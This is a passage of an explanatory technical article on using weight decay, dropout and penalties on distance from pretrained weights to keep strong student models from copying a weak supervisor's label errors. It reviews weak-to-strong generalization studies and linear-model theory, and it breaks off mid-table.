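# Weight decay, dropout and norm penalties for strong models trained on a weak supervisor's labels

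## Background: how a strong student comes to fit its supervisor's mistakes

Regularization restricts training so that a model fits its training labels less closely than it otherwise could. Weight decay shrinks the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) slightly toward zero at every step. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Norm penalties penalize large weights, or large changes from the weights the model started with. Engineers have long used all three against noise in ordinary training data. They are also obvious methods to try on a newer problem, in which a capable model learns from a less capable model's labels and picks up the weaker model's mistakes along with the task.

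Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels is a stand-in for a problem that developers expect to face when the supervisors are people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping language models, people rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the outputs they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, they may not be able to, and some of their ratings will be wrong.

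### The three-model setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with existing models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by putting a small language model in the human's place. They trained three models for each task. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model fine-tuned (trained further on one task) with true labels. Its predictions on new examples are the weak labels, some of which are wrong. The strong student is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned only on the weak labels. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on true labels, and its performance shows what the student could have reached with correct supervision.

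Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. The same gain in PGR means a larger gain in accuracy when the gap is wider. In this example, a PGR gain of 0.1 is a gain of 3 points in accuracy. If the ceiling were only 5 points above the supervisor, it would be a gain of half a point.

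Plain fine-tuning on weak labels usually produces a student that outperforms its supervisor. On 22 language classification tasks, Burns and colleagues found that students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap between the supervisor and the same student trained on correct labels, even when the supervisor was very weak. Very large students often recovered more than 50%. On a reward-modelling task, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the language experiment with public models (Llama 3 8B as student, Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor) and found that the student recovered some of the gap on all 21 datasets that left any room for improvement.

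More recent work still uses PGR. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat-preference data and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same data, though they had unlimited access to a server that scored their predictions against the true labels. When the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

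### Two kinds of error, two kinds of overfitting

How wrong labels affect the student depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the errors are random, with 30% of the labels in a yes/no task flipped by chance. Among inputs of any recognisable type, about 70% of the labels are still right, so a student that learns the best prediction for each type learns the correct answers. But a student can learn a systematic error just as it learns the task. If the supervisor is wrong on every question containing a negation, the best prediction of the label on those questions is the wrong answer, and more training data only reinforces it.

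Burns and colleagues tested the difference directly. They trained simple linear classifiers on one model's internal representation of a set of science questions, some using all the features and some only the first few. A classifier with more features could therefore reproduce exactly what one with fewer features did. When the smaller classifier supervised the larger, the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and agreed with it considerably more often than the supervisor was right. The team then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, flipping some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

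One experiment tested an extreme case of systematic supervisor errors by adding a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so the student could imitate the supervisor by simply copying that verdict. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, compared with roughly 0.2 on the original tasks.

Learning a supervisor's mistakes differs from textbook overfitting, in which a model memorises individual training examples, wrong labels included, and more data usually helps. A student that learns its supervisor's pattern of error will repeat it on questions nobody has labelled. EleutherAI point out that a perfect imitator gets a PGR of 0 on a separate test set, a result that has nothing to do with memorising single data points. More data makes this kind of overfitting worse. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited weak labels, plain training should end in perfect imitation.

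Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) worked this out exactly for linear regression in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student has the same capacity as its teacher and is trained with no penalty and no early stopping. It can still beat the teacher, because a limited number of teacher-labelled inputs acts as a regularizer and keeps it from copying the teacher completely. Depending on the noise and on how the data's variance is spread over its directions, there can be a limit beyond which more labels pass on the teacher's errors and the advantage disappears. They cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that found the same decline in practice.

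### The rise and fall of accuracy during training

Imitation is easy to measure given the true labels. A student that was always right would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor on exactly 60% of questions, so any agreement above that has to come from questions both get wrong. Burns and colleagues found consistently high agreement on all their tasks, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

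They also tracked accuracy on true test labels during training. Accuracy mostly kept rising when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the student was much larger, it often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training data). On reward modelling the team trained for a single epoch, so the student saw each example once. The decline there can't come from repeated exposure to the same wrong labels, and late in training the student was learning what its supervisor tends to get wrong.

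To measure how much fitting the supervisor's mistakes hurt the student, the researchers compared the final student with the one they would have had if they had stopped training when it performed best on the true labels.

| Task | Stopping by true labels, compared with | Approximate gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | the end of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | stopping by weak labels | 10 points |
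| Reward modelling | the end of training | 5 points |

Using true labels to decide when to stop training is not a usable method, and Burns and colleagues call it cheating. It requires true labels, which a weak supervisor can't provide, and anyone who had enough of them could train on them instead. The figures are also slightly inflated, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. They still give a rough idea of how much a student loses by training too long. A regularizer could exceed them, because a penalty changes the path that training takes, while early stopping only picks a point on the existing path.

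In the same paper, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which compares the same student at different points in training rather than students of different sizes. But it does mean the overfitting in these experiments may be mild. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have trouble reproducing the errors of smaller models from limited data, and they warn that future models may be much better at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

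In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report the same overfitting outside classification, in language models learning mathematics. They also found that the obvious remedy, deleting the labels that look wrong, can lower the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then generalizes poorly to hard ones. Regularization, by contrast, does not change the data.

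### Why training longer can undo a correct answer

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) presents a small mathematical model in which the student's accuracy rises and then falls. Each input contains two signals that indicate its class, plus a patch of noise. Some signals are easy, while the hard ones can appear with either sign for the same class. The weak supervisor is a linear network, so it cannot use the hard signals, and on inputs that have no others its labels are no better than chance. The student is a two-layer network whose units respond to one sign and ignore the other, so it can use the hard signals.

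The student can outperform the supervisor by learning from mixed inputs, which contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly, so the student is trained on the hard signal alongside a correct label. Oh and colleagues prove that, given enough data, there is an early point in training at which the student predicts the true label for every training input, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly. Its error on new inputs is then close to zero.

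Later in training, the student starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Gradient descent, which reduces the training loss step by step, adjusts the weights for each example in proportion to how badly the model currently fits it. Once the student fits the correct labels well, those examples have little effect. The wrongly labelled hard inputs, whose labels the student now confidently contradicts, keep nearly their full effect and come to dominate the updates. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, the student reached near-perfect test accuracy, then became less accurate as it went on to fit the remaining labels. Oh and colleagues prove the early correction but not the later decline, which is an observation with an intuitive explanation.

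Fitting every wrong label does not always harm the student, though. With 2,000 examples instead of 20,000, the student ended well above its supervisor even after it had fitted the weak labels completely. At that size, the network memorises much of its data through the noise patches and keeps what it has learned about the signals. With 75 examples, the student stayed close to the supervisor's level. There was a similar rise and decline on altered images of handwritten digits, where the student was 1.4 points worse than the supervisor with 500 training images, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. The student's results on the digits varied by 1 to 4 points from run to run, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

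### The argument for regularizing

If the student learns the task first and the errors later, something that holds it back should keep more of the task than of the errors. Burns and colleagues drew this inference themselves and suggested that better early stopping or regularization might help substantially. In its usual form a regularizer changes what training minimises:

$$\text{loss on the weak labels} + \lambda \times \text{penalty on the weights}$$

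The coefficient λ (lambda) is the penalty strength. At zero this is plain fine-tuning, and at very large values the student barely learns anything from its labels. The case for adding such a term to weak-to-strong training rests on three premises:

1. Fitting the supervisor's errors takes more movement of the weights, or larger weights, than fitting the task.
2. A penalty on movement or size therefore suppresses the errors before it suppresses the task.
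3. Developers can choose the strength of the penalty without true labels.

The first is supported by intuition and, for one kind of error, by a proof. A pretrained model presumably already represents the task in some form, so, as Burns and colleagues write, "we should not need to change the model too much" to elicit it. EleutherAI described a similar idea in Bayesian terms: the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student's prior favors the truth, and a regularizer can act as such a prior.

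In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) studied a network with one hidden layer on inputs that fall into clusters, where every input in a cluster has the same true label. They proved that the network fits only the correct labels while its weights stay close to their starting values, and that the weights must move far from those values to fit the corrupted labels. In their experiment on handwritten digits, with half the labels corrupted at random, a network whose training was stopped early still predicted the true label for nearly all its training images.

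But the theorem needs the wrong labels to be a minority within *every* cluster (at most a quarter, for two classes labelled −1 and +1). A weak supervisor that misunderstands one type of question gets most of that cluster wrong, so the theorem does not apply. The network also starts from random weights, whereas the strong student starts from pretrained ones. There is also some direct evidence against the premise, because some systematic errors are easy to learn. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest prompts, a very simple pattern, students overfitted to the errors much faster than they did with a real supervisor's errors.

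This also bears on the second premise. A penalty applies to weight changes regardless of whether they serve the task or the errors. It first removes the changes that reduce the loss least relative to the penalty they add. A few scattered wrong labels each need their own adjustment, so those adjustments will go early. A single simple rule that accounts for a third of the supervisor's labels reduces the loss a lot for a small added penalty, so it may outlast the finer parts of the task.

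The 10-point gap between stopping by weak labels and stopping by true labels already casts doubt on the third premise, since a student scores better against weak labels when it copies their errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that unlabelled data can be insufficient in principle, however much there is. It constructs two situations with identical inputs, supervisor predictions and students, which no amount of unlabelled data can tell apart. In one, a student trained on a given supervisor has a mean squared error 3 units lower than that supervisor's; in the other, it is 1 unit higher. The theorems cover linear students and the choice between supervisors, but the same problem arises when comparing two students that differ only in λ. The difference in their true errors depends on the true labels at the points where they disagree, so the comparison requires some true labels,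 though possibly few.

Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout without significant improvement, so either the argument fails somewhere, at least in their setting, or their trial was too limited to show an effect.

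## Weight decay: shrinking the student's weights toward zero

Standard optimizers include weight decay, so it takes almost no extra work to try. It also has the most detailed weak-to-strong theory of any regularizer, because its effect on a linear model has an exact formula. In that theory, a penalty can help the student only under certain conditions, and ordinary fine-tuning applies far less decay than the theory assumes.

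### The L2 penalty and AdamW

The L2 penalty adds the squared length of the weight vector, meaning the sum of the squares of all the weights, to the training loss:

$$\text{loss on the weak labels} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The gradient of the penalty is λw. With learning rate η (eta, the size of each step) and g for the gradient of the loss on the labels, one step of plain gradient descent becomes

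$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g + \lambda w) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\, g$$

The right-hand side describes weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number just below 1 and then takes the usual step. The two methods are therefore identical for plain gradient descent, and people often use their names interchangeably.

Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, and under Adam an L2 penalty and weight decay have different effects. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so that all weights move at a similar pace. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the λw term too. If two weights are equal in size but one has typical gradients of 1 and the other 0.01, the penalty shrinks the second about 100 times as fast as the first.

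Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces true weight decay under such optimizers. Their alternative, AdamW, separates the shrinking step from the gradient step, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. On image classification, it cut test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), L2 penalties and weight decay also aren't equivalent under gradient descent with momentum.

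This matters for weak-to-strong training because training relies most on the weights with the largest gradients to fit the labels, including wrong labels, and Adam with an L2 penalty restrains those weights least. A report that "weight decay" did nothing therefore means little unless we know which version the experimenters used.

### Equal variances: every weight shrinks alike

Suppose the student and the supervisor are both linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. The features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The true weights are $w_*$, and the supervisor has learned $w_t = w_* + e$, where e is its error. (The subscript t stands for "teacher", the usual word for the supervisor in this literature.) The student sees unlimited inputs with the supervisor's predictions as labels, and it minimises squared error plus an L2 penalty, a method called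 ridge regression. This amounts to minimising

$$\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w_s = \frac{w_t}{1+\lambda}$$

The student is a scaled-down copy of its supervisor. If the supervisor's error is orthogonal to the truth (the two vectors are at right angles), the student's own error is

$$\lVert w_s - w_*\rVert^2 = \frac{\lambda^2\lVert w_*\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

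The first term in the numerator is the damage from shrinking the truth. The second is what remains of the supervisor's mistake. With a true vector of squared length 1 and a supervisor error of squared length 0.5, the numbers are:

| Penalty strength λ | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.360 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.660 |

The student beats its supervisor at any strength λ between 0 and 2, and does best at λ = 0.5, which is the squared length of the supervisor's error. The best λ always equals that squared length when the true vector has length 1, so choosing λ well requires knowing how wrong the supervisor is.

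Shrinking helps here because the supervisor's weight vector is too long. Its squared length is 1.5, while the true vector's is 1, so shrinking it slightly brings it closer to the true vector. A small uniform penalty helps exactly when the overlap between the supervisor's weight vector and its error, $w_t \cdot e$, is positive, and here it is 0.5. If the supervisor's weights are already too small, the overlap is negative and shrinking them further makes the student worse.

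Suppose the task is a yes/no question and the model answers yes when its output is positive. Shrinking every weight by the same factor never changes the sign of an output, so the student gives the same answer as its supervisor to every question, at every λ. Its squared error falls by a third, but its PGR, measured in accuracy, stays at 0. A penalty can change answers only if it shrinks some directions more than others.

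### Unequal variances: the penalty as a filter

It does this as soon as the inputs vary more along some directions than others. (A direction here is a weighted combination of features.) In a direction where the inputs have variance s, the student keeps the share

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

of the supervisor's weight. A weight on a high-variance direction affects the predictions a great deal, so removing it would badly hurt the fit to the labels, and the student keeps nearly all of it. A weight on a low-variance direction does little for the fit and costs just as much in penalty, so most of it goes.

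This helps a lot when the true function depends on high-variance directions and the supervisor's error is in low-variance ones. Suppose the true function depends on one direction with variance 1 and has weight 1 there. The supervisor has learned that weight exactly, but it has also learned a spurious weight of 1 in each of 50 directions with variance 0.01. Its squared prediction error is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as before. With λ = 0.1, the student keeps 91% of the true weight and 9% of each spurious one, and its error drops to about 0.012. The lowest error possible with uniform shrinkage was 0.333.

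The formula depends only on a direction's variance, not on whether the direction carries the task or the supervisor's mistakes. If the mistakes occupied the high-variance direction and the task occupied the other 50 directions, the same penalty would keep 91% of the mistakes and 9% of the task.

### Early stopping applies a similar filter

A linear student that starts with all its weights at zero learns high-variance directions first. After training for time t (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), it has learned the share $1-e^{-st}$ of the supervisor's weight in a direction of variance s. Stopping at time t therefore resembles training to the end with a penalty of about 1/t:

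| Variance s | Share kept with penalty λ = 0.1 | Share learned by time t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% |

Early stopping separates high-variance from low-variance directions somewhat more sharply than weight decay does, because it barely shrinks the high-variance ones. Otherwise the two filters are similar enough that results about one are a reasonable guide to the other.

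Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, used this to show that a student can outperform its supervisor even when both are much simpler than a large language model. Their networks have two layers. The first consists of random units that never change, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the units' outputs. The student has many more units than the supervisor. The supervisor gets unlimited true labels and fits them as well as it can, so all of its error comes from having too few units.

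Such a supervisor can't represent the true function exactly. Its closest approximation includes error components in many other directions, mostly low-variance ones. If the true function lies in high-variance directions, a student that stops training at the right time has learned it and very little of the error. In simulations with supervisors of 16 to 256 units and a student of 16,384, the student's error at the best stopping time was roughly proportional to the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.85. Reducing the supervisor's error tenfold would therefore reduce the student's about seventyfold. When trained to convergence, the student copied the supervisor, including its errors.

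Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain. Scale the true function so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and write $L_T$ for the supervisor's error and $L_S$ for the student's. Then, at any stopping time,

$$L_S \ge \tfrac{3}{4}\,L_T^2$$

This bound allows a large improvement when the supervisor is good. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could in principle be as low as 0.0075. If the supervisor has barely learned anything and its error is 0.9, the student's error is at least 0.6. Training a chain of students, each on the previous one's labels, doesn't remove this limit, because a similar bound (with ¼ in place of ¾) applies to every student in the chain.

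The proof needs only two properties. Scaling down the supervisor's predictions must not bring them closer to the truth, and scaling down the student's predictions must not bring them closer to the supervisor's. A ridge student with unlimited data also has the second property, so the limit applies to L2 penalties as well as to early stopping. The example with 50 spurious directions went far below the limit only because its supervisor lacks the first property; scaling down all of that supervisor's predictions by a third would have improved them.

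Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that the limit is attainable up to a constant factor. Their result relies on a standard approximation that treats the random features as Gaussian, which they checked in simulations but did not prove. It also requires the true function to have a single degree of complexity and be simple enough for the supervisor to learn. If the function is too complex for the supervisor, the student can improve by at most a constant factor. If it mixes several degrees, the gain can fall short of the limit because each part needs a different stopping time. A single λ probably has the same weakness, because a strength that filters errors well from one part of a task may be too weak or too strong for another.

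### A supervisor that is already well regularized

Medvedev and colleagues trained their supervisor on labels without noise. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a supervisor trained on noisy labels and asked how the benefit of the student's penalty depends on the supervisor's penalty.

Both of their models use ridge regression on d uncorrelated features of equal variance. The supervisor learns from $n_t$ examples whose true labels carry random noise of variance σ², using a penalty $\lambda_t$. The student learns from $n_s$ fresh inputs with the supervisor's labels, using a penalty $\lambda_s$. Two ratios, $\gamma_t = d/n_t$ and $\gamma_s = d/n_s$, give the number of features per training example. A student with $\gamma_s$ above 1 is over-parameterized: it has more weights than examples. The best penalty for the supervisor is $\sigma^2\gamma_t$,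 which grows with the noise and shrinks as the supervisor gets more data. Moniri and Hassani's Theorem 5, which holds in the limit of large d, $n_t$ and $n_s$, distinguishes three cases:

- If the supervisor's penalty is at or above its optimum ($\lambda_t \ge \sigma^2\gamma_t$), the student never beats it, whatever $\lambda_s$ is.
- If the supervisor's penalty is below its optimum and the student is under-parameterized ($\gamma_s < 1$), the student beats it for every $\lambda_s$ between 0 and some upper limit.
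- If the supervisor's penalty is below its optimum and the student is over-parameterized ($\gamma_s > 1$), the student beats it only for $\lambda_s$ between a lower and an upper limit, and in some settings not at all.

The first case follows from the overlap between the supervisor's weights and its own error. For a ridge supervisor, the average overlap is a positive number times $(\sigma^2\gamma_t - \lambda_t)$. It is zero at the supervisor's best penalty and negative beyond it, so in either case shrinking the weights further does not help. In this model, a penalty on the student only makes up for too small a penalty on the supervisor.

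Weight decay in the student doesn't fully make up for its absence in the supervisor. One of Moniri and Hassani's simulations uses 500 features, 2,000 examples for each model and noise of variance 1. According to their formulas, a supervisor trained with no penalty has an error of 0.333, leaving out the noise in the test labels, which no model can predict. A student trained with any penalty below 0.75 has a lower error, and the best penalty, about 0.23, lowers it to 0.263. The supervisor would have reached 0.236 with its own best penalty, which is 0.25 in this setup.

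An over-parameterized student starts at a disadvantage, because it has too few examples to recover everything the supervisor knows. For any penalty to help, the supervisor must be far enough below its own optimum. Moniri and Hassani's formula for the difference between the two errors makes this precise:

$$\frac{\sigma^2\gamma_t-\lambda_t}{\sqrt{(1+\gamma_t+\lambda_t)^2-4\gamma_t}} \;>\; \frac{1+q}{3-q}, \qquad q=\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\gamma_s}}$$

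(The preprint prints a different condition in the theorem itself, apparently through a slip in the algebra. The printed version would allow a gain from a supervisor arbitrarily close to its optimum, where the formula for the errors gives a loss at every $\lambda_s$.)

The gains in this regime can be tiny. In the over-parameterized simulation, the student has 416 examples for 500 features, the noise variance is 4 and the supervisor's best penalty is 1. By the condition above, no student penalty helps unless the supervisor's penalty is below about 0.33. If the supervisor's penalty is 0.3, the student's must be between roughly 0.05 and 0.78 to help, and the best choice lowers the error from 0.70 to 0.68. A developer who couldn't measure the true error would have trouble finding that range.

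Penalties do better in Moniri and Hassani's second model, which is also closer to a pretrained student. The penalty is lighter along one direction, which the student learned in pretraining and which is correlated with the truth. The student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty, but only if that correlation is strong enough. They point out that this unequal penalty is mathematically the same as an ordinary L2 penalty on a final layer trained on top of the pretrained features. An equal penalty on the weights can therefore be an unequal penalty on what the model computes, and whether it helps depends on how well pretraining has matched the features to the task.

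### Penalties and scaling laws

The same pattern shows up in how fast errors fall with more data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained both models on random features with an L2 penalty and increased n, the number of true labels used to train the supervisor. The error falls roughly as a negative power of n, and they asked whether the student's exponent can be more negative than the supervisor's.

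If the supervisor has the best possible penalty and width, the student can't improve on its rate. If the supervisor's penalty is too weak, so that most of its error comes from fitting noise, a student with the right penalty and size can always improve on its rate. Except for very smooth target functions, the student can reach the best possible rate even when the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all as n grows. In some settings, the student also improves the rate when the supervisor's error comes mainly from being too simple.

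The difference can be large. In one setting their theorems cover, a badly under-regularized supervisor has an error proportional to $n^{-0.1}$, where $n$ is the number of true labels, while its student's error is proportional to $n^{-2/3}$. With a thousand times as many true labels, the supervisor's error halves and the student's falls to a hundredth of its previous value.

The rate improves only if the student effectively fits fewer directions than its supervisor did, whether because of a stronger penalty, fewer features or fewer examples. This is an odd requirement for a strong student, since it means the student's advantage in these results comes from fitting fewer directions rather than from having more capacity.

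This doesn't contradict Medvedev and colleagues, whose optimally trained supervisor still performed much worse than its student. Their supervisor was optimal only for its small number of units, while for Wu and colleagues' optimal supervisor, the number of units is optimized too.

For weak-to-strong training of language models, these results predict a benefit mainly when the supervisor has overfitted to noise. Such overfitting is quite possible in a small model fine-tuned on few labels, but much less clear in a supervisor whose developers tuned it carefully on true labels and whose remaining mistakes come from not understanding the task.

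### Gains without any penalty

The student doesn't always need an explicit penalty, since Zeinalpour and Najafi's student beats its supervisor with neither a penalty nor early stopping. Some of this work does describe regularizing the student as essential. Medvedev and colleagues correctly call early stopping crucial in their setting, because their student has unlimited inputs and would otherwise copy its supervisor perfectly.

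Limiting the number of labelled inputs also acts as a filter. With m labelled inputs and p weights, where m is smaller than p, the student recovers only the part of the supervisor's weight vector that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by the inputs. On average over random draws of the inputs, the student keeps a fraction of the supervisor's weight in each direction, and these fractions sum to m across all p directions. The fraction is at least as large in high-variance directions as in low-variance ones, much as with the weight-decay factor $s/(s+\lambda)$. Once m reaches p, the student copies the supervisor exactly.

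How well this works depends on how quickly the variances fall across directions. If the i-th largest variance is $i^{-\alpha}$ with α between 1 and 2, and m is a fixed fraction of p, Zeinalpour and Najafi find that the student beats its supervisor at every fraction below 1. For α between 2 and about 2.4, the student beats its supervisor only above a critical fraction. If all the variances are equal, limited data shrinks the true signal and the error by the same proportion, and they conclude that the student needs an explicit ridge penalty. This agrees with Moniri and Hassani's over-parameterized case, where $\lambda_s$ must exceed a positive threshold if the supervisor is any better than always predicting zero.

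In a second model, which uses random features, limiting the number of student units can provide the filtering instead. Extra labels then help the student rather than reducing its advantage.

So the student needs something, though not necessarily weight decay, to keep it from copying its supervisor completely. A language model may have billions of weights and only tens of thousands of weak labels to train on. If the results for linear models carry over at all to this case, plain fine-tuning already filters out some of the supervisor's errors, which leaves less for an added penalty to remove.

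### Why ordinary settings barely shrink a fine-tuned model

In these linear models the student starts at zero and usually trains until the penalty has had its full effect, whereas fine-tuning starts from large pretrained weights and is usually short. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), the typical weight decay in language-model training is 0.1. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, explain that the AdamW in common libraries multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Fine-tuning uses small learning rates, which weaken the decay. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the decay shrinks the weights by one part in a million per step, or about 0.1% over 1,000 steps.

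 Stronger settings have a visible effect only when they are far outside the usual range:

| Decay coefficient λ | Shrinkage after 1,000 steps at learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 100 | 63% |

The best penalty in the first worked example, λ = 0.5, divided the weights by 1.5, which is a reduction of a third. To match that in this run, the decay coefficient would have to be about 40, or 400 times the usual value. (Loshchilov and Hutter's original version of AdamW doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate, so coefficients from the two versions aren't comparable.)

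The decay is also small next to the updates. An Adam step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.00001. For a weight of 0.02, the decay in the same step is 0.00000002, or 500 times less. Stopping the run this early also regularizes the student much more strongly than the decay does. The total training time, steps multiplied by learning rate, is 0.01, which corresponds to a penalty of about 100 by the 1/t rule. The rule comes from plain gradient descent and holds only loosely for Adam, but the decay of 0.1 is a thousand times smaller than that penalty.

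Wang and Aitchison describe the current weights under AdamW as a running average of past updates that reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. In this example that is a million steps, though the run lasts only 1,000. *Straight to Zero* reports that they recommend a timescale of around the total number of epochs by the end of training. For a single epoch of 1,000 steps, that would require a decay coefficient of 100. But their experiments trained networks from scratch, where losing the starting weights does no harm. In fine-tuning, the starting weights hold everything the model learned in pretraining, and a coefficient of 100 would shrink their contribution to the final weights by 63%.

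Shrinking weights toward zero is the main difficulty in applying the linear theory to a pretrained student. A linear model with zero weights merely hasn't learned the task yet, whereas a language model with zero weights has also lost its grammar and its knowledge of the world. In Moniri and Hassani's third model, a small nonlinear network, the student has a hard skill from pretraining and learns an easy one from a supervisor that lacks the hard one. Strong decay would wear away the hard skill, and the weak labels could not restore it.

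Some networks tolerate uniform shrinking better than this suggests. Normalization layers can make the output of parts of a network stay the same when all the weights in those parts shrink by a common factor. Decay doesn't directly erase anything there, but it doesn't restrain the student much either, because an update of a given size changes smaller weights by a larger proportion. Strong decay in such layers can make the student move faster toward its labels.

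When AdamW is used on a pretrained student, weight decay is thus either too weak to matter or strong enough to damage what the student learned in pretraining. A penalty that pulls the weights toward their pretrained values instead of zero avoids this particular problem.

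## Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

A distance penalty pulls the student's weights back toward their pretrained values, whereas weight decay pulls them toward zero, where the model has no abilities. Even a very strong distance penalty therefore leaves the student's pretrained abilities intact. This works well against random label errors, especially when the pretrained model is already good at the task. There is less evidence for the kind of errors a weak supervisor makes, and the gains look smaller.

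### The penalty and the ball

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed the penalty in 2018 under the name L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". With $w_0$ for the pretrained weights, training minimises

$$\text{loss on the weak labels} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$$

If $w_0$ is zero, this is the ordinary L2 penalty. One step of plain gradient descent becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g - \eta\lambda\,(w-w_0)$$

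so each step undoes a small fraction of the student's movement so far. A new output layer, such as the one that turns a language model into a yes/no classifier, has no pretrained values to return to. It needs ordinary weight decay or no penalty at all.

Unlike weight decay, this penalty can be strong enough to limit the student's movement noticeably without damaging the student. Take the earlier run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and suppose the optimizer applies the pull toward the pretrained weights separately from the gradient step, as AdamW does with weight decay. A coefficient of 0.1 still has almost no effect. But if all the updates pushed in the same direction, a coefficient of 100 would reduce the student's total movement by about 37%, and a coefficient of 1,000 would reduce it by 90%. Weight decay with a coefficient of 1,000 would erase nearly everything the student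 learned in pretraining. The main drawback of the distance penalty is that it uses more memory, because training has to keep a copy of the pretrained weights alongside the weights being trained.

Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, use a hard limit instead of a penalty. For each layer i with weight matrix $W_i$ and pretrained values $W_i^{(0)}$, they require

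$$\lVert W_i - W_i^{(0)}\rVert_F \le D_i$$

where the Frobenius norm on the left is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The allowed weights form a ball of radius $D_i$ around the pretrained ones. Whenever a training step takes a layer outside its ball, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point on the surface. In a linear model with squared loss, the two methods are interchangeable, because every penalty strength λ leads to the same weights as some radius.

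Li and Zhang measured how far each layer of ResNet-18, an image network, moves in ordinary fine-tuning. The movements were small compared with the pretrained weights, but the top layers moved much further than the bottom ones, so a single radius for all layers restrains only the top ones. They therefore chose a separate radius for each layer, increasing it by a constant factor from one part of the network to the next one up, so that it restrains the lower layers too.

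### How the best strength depends on the start

The linear example with equal variances, in which the true vector $w_*$ has squared length 1 and the supervisor's orthogonal error e has squared length 0.5, shows how much the choice of centre matters. With a distance penalty, the student ends at a weighted average of its supervisor and its own starting point:

$$w_s = \frac{w_t + \lambda w_0}{1+\lambda}$$

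If the starting point's own error, $w_0 - w_*$, is orthogonal to e, the student's error is

$$\lVert w_s - w_*\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert e\rVert^2 + \lambda^2\lVert w_0-w_*\rVert^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

Suppose the student's pretrained weights are 0.8 times the true vector. Its error before fine-tuning is then 0.04, compared with the supervisor's 0.5. At λ = 0.5, which was the best strength for a student pulled toward zero, the error after fine-tuning is 0.227. The best strength is now 12.5, where the error is 0.037. For any λ below 5.75, fine-tuning makes the student worse.

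The best λ equals the supervisor's squared error divided by the starting point's squared error, so it changes a great deal with the quality of the start:

| Starting point | Error with no fine-tuning | Best λ | Error at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
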